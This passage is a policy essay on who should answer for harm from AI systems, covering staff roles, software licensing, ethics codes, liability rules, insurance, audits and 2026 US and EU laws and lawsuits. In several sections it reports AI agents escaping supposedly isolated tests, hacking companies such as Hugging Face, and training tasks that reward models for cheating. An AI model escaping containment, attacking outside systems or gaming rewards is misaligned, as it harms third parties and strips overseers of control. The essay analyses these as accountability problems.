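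A death in Arizona fits her account. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB blamed her distraction, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

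Vasquez was at fault, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber had designed a job that consisted almost entirely of doing that, and punishing her did nothing to improve the job.

The same objection applies to schemes that would punish junior staff at AI developers, such as the people on call when OpenAI's agents first misbehaved. It also applies to some safeguards that sound reassuring. Suppose a developer requires an employee to approve everything an agent does, and 3,000 actions reach her in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than ten seconds for each. Her approval does little to protect the public, but it lets the company blame her if something goes wrong.

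Elish chose well-known accidents, so her work can't show how often frontline operators take the blame. They don't always take it, since British regulators fined TSB's chief information officer rather than the people who ran its data centres.

### Five people who might answer

| | What she usually knows | What she can stop | What she stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Her own part of the system, in detail | Her own work, and sometimes a test | Her job |
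| Safety researcher | How the model behaved in tests | Often nothing, though she can warn people | Her job, her shares and her access to the models |
| Manager who approves a release | A summary of the tests | The release, unless someone overrules her | A bonus or promotion if the release is late |
| Chief executive | What her managers tell her | Any release | Customers and investors, and possibly her job |
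| Board | Mostly what the chief executive tells it | Any release, if it is willing to dismiss the chief executive | Mainly reputation, since insurance usually covers directors |

These are typical positions, and a particular developer may arrange things differently.

An engineer should answer for what she controls, such as faking a test result or switching off a monitor without permission. She may control more than she realises. For *The ethical agency of AI developers*, Tricia Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie interviewed 40 people who build AI, and found that they had some authority to step in for ethical reasons but often didn't notice how many ethical decisions they were making. But an engineer rarely chooses what the company builds or when it goes on sale. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig argues that biases in AI models come largely from decisions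 that people far above any engineer make about data, goals and business models.

The safety researcher usually knows most about the danger. Penalising her for a release she couldn't prevent would be a mistake, because researchers would learn to attach a warning to everything, or to avoid tests that might find a problem. She can already lose a lot by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they didn't promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and dropped it after journalists published the documents.

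Her standing inside the company may also be weakening. Donig, who tracks what she calls the responsible tech workforce, reports that ethics posts fell from 58% of its jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical work on compliance grew to 66%, and that many of the remaining ethics posts are temporary. The percentages don't show how many people lost their jobs, because the number of ethics posts would be unchanged if the whole field had grown about sevenfold. They also cover a much wider group than safety researchers at AI developers.

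The manager who approves the release is a better person to hold accountable, because she can block it. A duty like the one in Britain's Senior Managers Regime would give her a reason to do so. At present, a delay probably hurts her because she misses a target, while an accident mostly hurts other people. But it would be unfair to hold her to a standard she couldn't meet from the summary she was given, so she needs the right to see the full results and talk to the researchers who produced them.

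A chief executive can stop any release, but she can also arrange matters so that bad news never reaches her. Suppose a safety researcher has an 80% chance of discovering a dangerous fault before release but only a 10% chance of stopping the release if she tries, while the chief executive has a 20% chance of hearing about the fault and a 90% chance of stopping the release if she tries. Acting alone, the researcher would prevent 8% of dangerous releases and the chief executive 18%. If the researcher's findings always went straight to the chief executive, and she acted on them, they would prevent 72%. A penalty on the chief executive might bring this about, because she can have the researcher report to her directly, but no penalty on the researcher can, because the researcher can't make the chief executive listen.

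The board has the most formal power but usually the least information. A committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay releases since 2024, for example, but it depends largely on the company for its evidence. A board can also find that it is unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned five days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

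### Why software never became a licensed profession

A civil engineer whose employer tells her to approve an unsafe bridge can answer that she would lose her licence. Software engineers can rarely give that answer, though Texas tried to change this.

Texas has restricted the title of engineer to people with a licence since 1937. In June 1998 its engineering board voted to license software engineers, according to an account by one of the board's advisers in Communications of the ACM. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, opposed this. In May 1999 the ACM's council called licensing "premature" and said it would not solve the problems of software quality. A year later the council withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the project had become mainly about licensing. Communications of the ACM published both decisions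 and the reasons for them.

Few people wanted the software engineering licence. Texas had 44 licensed software engineers in May 2002. A national examination started only in 2013, and its first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total. NCEES, the council that sets US engineering examinations, ended the examination after April 2019.

Most software engineers didn't need a licence, so this doesn't show that licensing would have failed to make software safer. Nearly all states exempted engineers who work for a company. An ACM task force concluded that the exemption would cover virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software, according to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM. The route to a licence was also badly designed, because candidates normally had to pass a general engineering exam first, which tested subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.

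David Parnas, a computer scientist and engineer, is the best-known supporter of licensing. In *Software Engineering* (2021), he argues that customers can't tell a competent software engineer from an incompetent one, and that the public is in danger when nobody checks. Licensed engineers are also supposed to put public safety before their employer's profit, which is one reason he expects employers to resist licensing. He thinks a licence achieves little unless the law allows only licensed people to build certain products.

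Parnas mentions the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the harm bad software can do, but it is doubtful evidence that licensing would help. Some of the people who approved the safety analysis and the pilots' training didn't know how powerful the software had become, and holding a licence would not have given them that information.

The task force objected that experts did not agree on what a software engineer must know, least of all for safety-critical systems. The examinations had become multiple choice after legal challenges to subjective marking, and the task force thought this was a poor way to test software engineering skill. Its other objections were that the pass mark was set for minimal competence and that a licence lasted for life in most states.

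The task force also worried that licensing software engineers would expose them to malpractice suits, and that juries and insurers might end up deciding what counted as good engineering. American courts had refused to allow such suits, partly because software engineering was not a licensed profession. People injured by faulty software might welcome the chance to sue, but the evidence from medicine gives little reason to think that suing individual engineers would make their work much safer.

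The ACM's council had a more basic worry that the public would take a licence as a promise of reliable software when nobody knew enough to make that promise. The ACM was not neutral, because it represents many of the people who would have needed licences. But its argument is still strong when applied to AI models, whose behaviour even their makers can't fully predict.

### What a licence for AI staff would have to test

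Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, finds it odd that society licenses the professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace them. He suggests starting with those who build high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, reviews the history of software licensing and expects little from licensing for AI. She puts more hope in audits before release and accountability afterwards, though she ranks the policies by judgement, not by measured results.

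If anyone did set up such a licence, Parnas's advice to test what people can do, and not what they know, would be a good start. Much of the failure at AI developers in 2026 involved skills that an examiner could test in a simulation, as with pilots:

- The examiner gives the candidate a test environment that is supposed to be isolated but has one open internet connection, and sees whether she finds it.
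- She checks a batch of tasks for model training, some of which would reward a model for cheating.
- She gets a series of alerts from a running evaluation, most of them harmless, and has to decide which runs to stop.
- She reads the full test results for a model and writes a summary for the person who will decide on its release. The examiner checks what she left out.

She would have to repeat the test often. The task force complained that engineering examinations took about three years to update, and AI developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time.

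Nobody could write a fair test of a practitioner's ability to predict whether a new model will behave well in real use, because nobody knows the correct answers. A licence could certify that she follows good practice where it exists, but it would have to state clearly that it certifies nothing more.

In construction, only the engineer who authorises the plans needs a licence, however many people drew them. An AI developer could likewise need one licensed signature for each release. But the developer could then keep asking licensed staff until someone agreed to sign. Suppose ten licensed people work there, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. If they judge independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will approve it. The rules would have to prevent the developer from ignoring the first refusal, for instance by sending it to a regulator. Otherwise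 the signatory would take the blame for a release she had little power to stop.

### Codes of ethics

Most AI developers and computing societies have preferred to publish principles. Mittelstadt cites a count of at least 84 sets of them by 2019, and a review which found that many resembled the principles of medical ethics. He argues that they will do less for AI than they did for medicine, because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks:

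1. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put it first. AI staff work mainly for companies that owe their main duty to shareholders.
2. Medicine has a long history of failures and reforms, from which doctors have worked out what a good doctor does.
3. It has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and detailed codes.
4. Doctors who break the rules can face a lawsuit or lose the right to practise.

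The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but an expelled member can go on working as before. The society has been even less willing to act against companies. A column in Communications of the ACM complains that it is reluctant to criticise technology companies and their leaders even when they blatantly violate its code.

Mittelstadt's comparison may make medicine look slightly better than it is, because malpractice law, part of his fourth support, has had little measurable effect on the quality of care. His second point is harder to dispute. A doctor usually finds out what happened to her patient, while someone who chooses the data for a model may never hear about the people it harmed and so has much less to learn from.

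In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics affects decisions in software development. They gave 63 students and 105 professional software engineers 11 scenarios that each involved an ethical decision, and told some of them to consider the ACM's code. This made no detectable difference to their answers.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size and half of the people without the code made the ethical choice in a given scenario, about 70% of those with the code would have had to make it for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Reading a code once is also a weak test of what years of working under one might do. But the result agrees with a review of many studies, cited by Mittelstadt, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour.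 Codes made a difference only where organisations had built them into their culture and enforced them.

### Letters and resignations

Some AI staff have acted as if they had a professional duty to the public, without the powers that usually go with one. In 2018 Google's staff protested against a contract with the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. The organisers of another protest at Google later said that the company had demoted or sidelined them. Mittelstadt takes some hope from the protests, but thinks it unacceptable that the public has to rely on individuals who are willing to risk such treatment.

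Safety researchers at the largest AI developers have more often protested by leaving. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and said he was frightened by the pace of AI development. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to change anything as a result.

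A resignation can draw attention to a problem, and the person gives up enough by leaving that others may take her seriously. But she can no longer object from inside the company. If four people in a team of ten would speak up against a risky release and three of them resign, the remaining team of seven has only one person who would speak up.

Staff have more influence when someone with legal power takes up their case. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to hear their objections to a plan that would have ended the non-profit parent's control of OpenAI's business. The following month, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. OpenAI had been talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the change, so the former employees were not the only influence on the decision and may have had little.

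Employees also have more influence when many of them act together. The letter that brought Altman back worked because more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff had signed it, and the company could not have carried on without them. They also had a financial reason to sign, since a sale of their shares was under way and depended on the company's survival. Slowing down would cost many of them money, so a letter calling for that would probably attract fewer signatures.

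To hear objections before people resign, an AI developer could let any researcher who worked on a model's safety tests attach a signed dissent to the results. The manager who approves the release would have to answer it in writing, and both documents would go to the board. The researcher still couldn't stop the release and might need the protection of whistleblower laws. But if the model later did harm, neither the manager nor the board could claim they hadn't been told of the objection.

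## Choosing legal duties for AI developers

A signed dissent makes it harder for managers to say that nobody warned them, but they may lose little by ignoring it unless the law holds someone responsible for the harm. Lawmakers can let victims sue an AI developer, with or without proof that it was careless. They can also require the developer to buy insurance or admit outside auditors, or make its executives personally liable.

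Shavell's four conditions for preferring liability to regulation are partly met here. Liability works better if the injurer understands the risk better than officials do, can pay for the harm and is likely to face a claim, and if lawsuits cost less than inspections. AI developers know far more about their models than any official, but they don't always know enough. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. Victims may know even less. If an agent copies a company's database and leaves no obvious trace, the company has no reason to sue anyone.

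### Negligence

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) favours holding a developer liable only if it was careless, because courts must then examine what people at the company did, not just the system they built. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, a court could ask whether a careful developer would have checked for itself that a test had no internet connection. Choi thinks a developer's argument that the model acted on its own would fail, because releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls is itself careless.

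Negligence gives developers much less reason to solve problems that nobody has solved. On Choi's account, a reasonable developer doesn't have to use cutting-edge research that isn't yet established in practice. A developer therefore isn't liable for lacking a method that nobody has, and gains little in court by paying for the research to find one. Discovering an expensive new safeguard may even raise the standard that courts later hold the developer to.

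The rule also doesn't cover near misses, because a victim must have suffered an injury. Courts often reject claims for purely financial losses, although they have made some exceptions for stolen data. A company that spends a month checking its systems after an agent breaks in may struggle to recover the cost.

Developers can use contracts to shift some of their liability to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms place liability on customers, who know less about the model than the developer does, but they can't bind a third party whose computers the agent attacks.

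### A malpractice standard

Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession. Choi thinks this approach might suit AI better than a single standard of reasonable care, because practices change quickly and experts disagree about them. Expert witnesses would have to testify about these customs, which would tell outsiders more about how developers work. A developer could still lose in court if it did something that no competent expert would defend.

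The malpractice standard would let a handful of companies set the custom by which they are judged. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that models had got out of tests and reached systems they shouldn't have, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). If weak isolation was normal across the industry, a court might excuse it under the malpractice standard but could find the whole industry careless under a standard of reasonable care.

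Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. Care seemed to improve in the worse-performing American states when courts stopped judging doctors by local practice. AI developers have no better-performing region to learn from, but a court could compare how they isolate dangerous tests with what banks or biology laboratories do.

### Strict liability

In the Los Angeles Times article, Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage. The law is traditionally stricter than his comparison suggests, because an owner whose tiger escapes and hurts someone is usually liable even if the cage had an excellent lock.

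Strict liability would make AI developers pay for harms that nobody yet knows how to prevent, which would give them a reason to fund research and run fewer dangerous tests. Choi objects that if developers don't know any affordable way to avoid the harm, strict liability can't get useful knowledge from them and only penalizes them. But he accepts that it suits people who think AI isn't ready for release, because they want to penalize releasing it.

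A stronger objection is that strict liability can drive useful models off the market. Suppose a model brings its users benefits worth 100 more than they pay for it, earns the developer a profit of 20 before any damages, and causes harm of 30 to other people. Under strict liability the developer would withdraw it, even though people overall would be better off by 90 if it stayed on sale. Critics of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill that would let people sue over AI under product liability law, make a broader version of this argument. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (Reason magazine, 2025) says that the bill would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI.

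Product liability is less strict than it sounds. Choi notes that courts now decide most product cases by asking what was reasonable, and it isn't settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims against a chatbot company to proceed. OpenAI is asking another Florida federal court to dismiss lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product.

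### When the loss is ten times the company's assets

All three rules depend on the developer being able to pay. Imagine a developer with assets of $10 billion whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. For $200 million a year, the developer could halve the risk. That would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year, so the precaution is well worth having. The developer's own position depends on the rule and on how much it can lose:

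| | Expected payment a year without the precaution | With the precaution | Most it would spend on the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if it could pay in full | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Strict liability, with $10 billion to lose | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Negligence, with $10 billion to lose | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |

Negligence works slightly better than strict liability here, because a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. But under either rule, the developer with $10 billion skips the $200 million precaution and leaves the risk unchanged. Courts can't fix this by raising the award to $300 billion, because the developer still can't lose more than the $10 billion it has.

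The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so for them the problem arises only in bigger catastrophes. But much of that value is expected future profit, which could vanish after a disaster, before any victim was compensated. A developer that is already running out of money has even less to lose.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Since nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge for the risk earlier. They would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost, in smaller cases where a similar failure did limited harm.

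Suppose the developer's model also causes an average of one smaller accident a year, which does $10 million of harm, and that the precaution would halve these too. There would then be an average of 100 small accidents for every catastrophe. The catastrophe would leave $90 billion unpaid, or $900 million for each small accident. If courts add that to every small award, the developer pays $910 million each time. The precaution then saves it $455 million a year on small accidents and $50 million on the catastrophe. The total, $505 million, equals the harm the precaution prevents, so the developer buys it.

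American courts would probably not award damages that large. The Supreme Court has said punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and Weil's method requires 90 times in this example. If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensation, each award would be $100 million, and the precaution would be worth only $100 million a year to the developer, half of what it costs. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, a restriction Weil would like to relax.

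The court would also have to know that there are 100 small accidents for each catastrophe, and nobody can measure that ratio for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. If the true number were 1,000, the right addition would be $90 million. A catastrophe might come without any smaller accident before it. A developer that faces a $910 million bill for a $10 million accident also has a very strong reason to hide the accident.

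### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require the developer to insure itself against the whole $100 billion. If the insurer charged the expected loss, the premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the developer would take the precaution to lower its premium. The insurer would compensate victims and would have a reason to inspect the developer.

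Supporters point to nuclear power. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal experts discussed basing AI insurance on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Under the act, the operator of each American nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about the most careless one, and a similar scheme might lead AI developers to watch one another.

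But the act caps what the industry owes at about that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle damage above it. If Congress gave the developer in the example the same cover and the same cap, the precaution would cut its premium by only $80 million. The nuclear model is better at compensating victims than at making operators careful. Nuclear plants are also inspected by a regulator that can close them.

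The $500 million saving also depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the precaution is working. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless developers the same, and the careful ones will gain nothing. Insurers of ordinary risks learn from thousands of past claims, but there are very few for advanced AI. One faulty model could also hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and if no insurer will sell the cover, requiring developers to buy it amounts to a ban.

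### Outside audits

An auditor can find a problem before anyone gets hurt, so audits don't depend on a victim who sues or a developer that can pay. For instance, an auditor could have noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. Audits are less useful against faults that no test yet reveals, and a developer may rely on a favourable report instead of thinking about those faults.

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may get the report it wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors hired by factories often reported that pollution was just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers randomly selected some factories to have auditors assigned to them, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported far more truthfully,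 and the factories then polluted less.

Pollution is easier to measure than a model's honesty, and Gujarat had many auditors to choose from. Few people outside the developers can audit an advanced model, and some of them hope to work for a developer. Still, a law can copy Gujarat's method of paying auditors. It can also stop developers from limiting what auditors examine. OpenAI's agreement with outside investigators, for example, left out the company's own response to the Hugging Face attack.

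### Personal liability for executives

The main reason to make executives personally liable is that they may gain from a release this year and leave before the harm appears. Fining them does little about very large losses, since an executive with $100 million can pay at most a thousandth of the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe. The threat of prison or a ban from the industry still frightens an executive whose company is bankrupt, and she can't transfer a prison sentence to an insurer.

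It is hard to prove that an executive knew about a danger, and a law that punishes only those who knew gives executives a reason not to find out. A duty to take reasonable steps, like the one in British banking, removes the excuse of ignorance because failing to ask is itself a breach. Even so, British regulators have rarely managed to punish anyone, and research on crime suggests that long sentences deter little if people don't expect to get caught. Some careful people might also refuse the job, leaving it to those who worry less about the risk.

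Shavell's conditions affect the six options differently:

| | Who has to understand the risk | If the developer can't pay | If no victim sues | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A court, which decides what care was reasonable | Weaker | No effect | High for each case |
| Malpractice standard | The industry, which sets the custom | Weaker, especially if staff must pay | No effect | High for each case |
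| Strict liability | The developer | Weakest | No effect | Lower for each case, but more cases |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Works up to the insured amount | Little effect | Premiums every year |
| Outside audits | The auditor | Still works | Still works | Fees every year |
| Executive liability | A regulator or prosecutor, who must prove the breach | Prison and bans still work | Works if officials act | High, but few cases |

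Negligence or strict liability may be enough for everyday harms, such as a company being hacked, if victims find out what happened, since the developer can usually pay. A government needs to act before a catastrophe happens, which in practice requires audits and the power to stop a release.

### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen reporting and transparency so far. These are the main laws they have passed:

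- California's AB 316 has applied since January 2026. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. She can still argue that she didn't cause it or couldn't have foreseen it.
- California's SB 53, in force since the same month, makes large developers publish their safety policies. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Staff who work on these risks can report a serious danger without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.
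- Illinois has passed a law that adds a duty for large developers to undergo outside audits.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and provides for fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- In the European Union, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess their risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. New product liability rules also cover software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, so people it injures will have to prove a defect but not carelessness.

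A developer with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion in Europe for a breach that carries a fine of at most $1 million in California.

California's reporting duty is also narrower than it looks, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or some link to a catastrophe. The duty may therefore not apply when an agent hacks a company but injures nobody, and it probably didn't apply to much of what happened in 2026.

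Existing criminal law fits these incidents badly. The main federal law against hacking requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, as Dickinson Wright explain, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant for its agents to attack Hugging Face. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to senators in September that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models in order to commit crimes.

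### What the White House has asked for

The Trump administration has resisted new rules and prefers to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed a "liability exemption" for developers. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

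In October the administration's new task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and threatened unspecified consequences for delay, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this approach, and that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or how courts would divide blame between developer and user.

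### Bills in Congress

None of the following proposals is law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

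The bill would close the gap over intent, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted the attack. It resembles a negligence rule, so it would push developers to use the safeguards they already have. But it covers only hacking. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, a related draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for outsiders to sue when an agent harms them.

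The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, relies on regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws and require more reporting.

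Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says it would require the largest developers to test their models, report major incidents, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

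That is a high bar, which a developer has an obvious interest in setting. The bill would also override some state laws on reporting and audits. In its favour, a judge would check the government's claims, which would give developers some protection against an administration that dislikes them.

The harshest proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, still in committee, that would ban superintelligence and pause some advanced development until a new federal department is running. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Because the prison terms would back up a licensing system, prosecutors could show that an executive went ahead without permission, which is a clearer question than whether she was careful enough.

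Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so any of these proposals would need Republican support.

### Investigations and lawsuits

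The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include exaggerating how safe a model is.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, mainly over harm to users of ChatGPT. On 28 September the state asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by outsiders. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and OpenAI had resumed training by then.

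Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Most of their claims are about misleading statements on safety and harm to children, but Iowa added a claim about the testing of agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On 12 November several non-profits asked a California court to stop five developers from building more advanced models.

California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, deals most directly with the Hugging Face attack. The state says the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety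 Failures* described the case a day after the filing.

An attorney general can sue without waiting for a victim, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of liability. It is much less clear how much the penalties would hurt OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which would barely affect OpenAI. If it instead counted a violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. The state is also seeking court orders and any profits made through the alleged misconduct, and these could matter more than the penalties.

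### Whether penalties make developers hide incidents

The main objection to all these penalties is that developers will stop telling anyone what went wrong. In California's case, for example, the attorney general put OpenAI's figure of 80 incidents in the opening pages of his complaint and in his public statement. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed, and may advise their clients to count incidents less carefully.

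In its complaint, however, the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. It may have been cautious because it feared a lawsuit, or its caution may have contributed to the state's decision to sue.

Critics of the developers can reply that companies hide failures even without the threat of punishment, because customers and investors might leave. RaDonda Vaught's hospital kept her error from the state long before prosecutors charged her. Outsiders can also expose an incident, as Hugging Face did when it announced the break-in before OpenAI had connected its own agents to it. Hawley criticizes executives who warn that AI could end the world while asking for special treatment. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls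 for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his prediction that developers who expected to be held liable would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their models.

Legal scholars add that lawsuits can reveal information. A court can order a developer to hand over documents, and under Choi's malpractice standard experts would have to describe the industry's customs in public. But this happens years after the event, and most cases settle before then. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked senators for more public information about incidents and how well safeguards work, so that other developers could learn from them.

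The disagreement is partly about numbers, so it helps to look at a developer's choice. Suppose an incident would cost it $50 million in damages and penalties if people knew about it, and there is a 30% chance that they will find out anyway. Each row of the table adds one rule to those above it:

| | Cost if it reports | Expected cost if it hides the incident |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting rules | $50 million | $15 million |
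| A $1 million fine for hiding it | $50 million | $15.3 million |
| Developers that report pay only the victims' losses, $20 million | $20 million | $15.3 million |
| Protected whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 60% | $20 million | $30.6 million |

So the objection is right about penalties on their own, and California's maximum fine barely changes the result. But reporting becomes cheaper than hiding the incident once the developer gets something for reporting and has to worry about its own staff. Without the last two rules, the fine for hiding the incident would have to be about $117 million to have the same effect. The figures are invented, and a developer that would lose a big customer by reporting might need a larger reward.

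### Combining protected reporting with liability

Pilots who promptly report an honest error to NASA can escape a penalty, and a law for AI could borrow that bargain with some changes. A pilot gains almost nothing from a mistake that could kill her, while a developer may have saved money by taking the risk. It therefore makes sense to protect staff more fully than the company:

1. Staff who report an incident keep their jobs and face no penalty for an honest error.
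2. A developer that reports within a few days pays compensation to anyone it harmed, but no fines or punitive damages.
3. Nobody can use the report itself as evidence in court. Victims and regulators can still use the developer's records, which it must keep.
4. The protection ends if the developer was reckless, or if it had reported the same fault before and left it alone.
5. A developer that hides an incident faces a fine large enough to matter, such as a share of its revenue.

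Victims would have to hear about incidents that affected them, or they would be unable to claim the promised compensation. Other developers would need a description of the fault without the details that would help someone copy the attack.

Under this bargain, developers would have to report incidents that hurt nobody, and could no longer wait to see whether anyone noticed. Critics such as Hawley would have to accept that some careless developers escape punishment. The bargain would weaken Weil's proposal most, because his proposal depends on punitive damages for the smaller accidents that the bargain would exempt. A legislature could keep those damages for developers that hid the accident or behaved recklessly. Limiting the damages this way would weaken the incentive to prevent catastrophes, so audits would have to compensate.

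Who receives the reports also matters. Under Anthropic's draft, developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, the only agency that could ask a judge to halt a model. American pilots distrusted a similar arrangement until NASA, which couldn't punish them, took over collecting the reports. A separate body could collect AI reports and pass on only those that showed an imminent danger or a crime.
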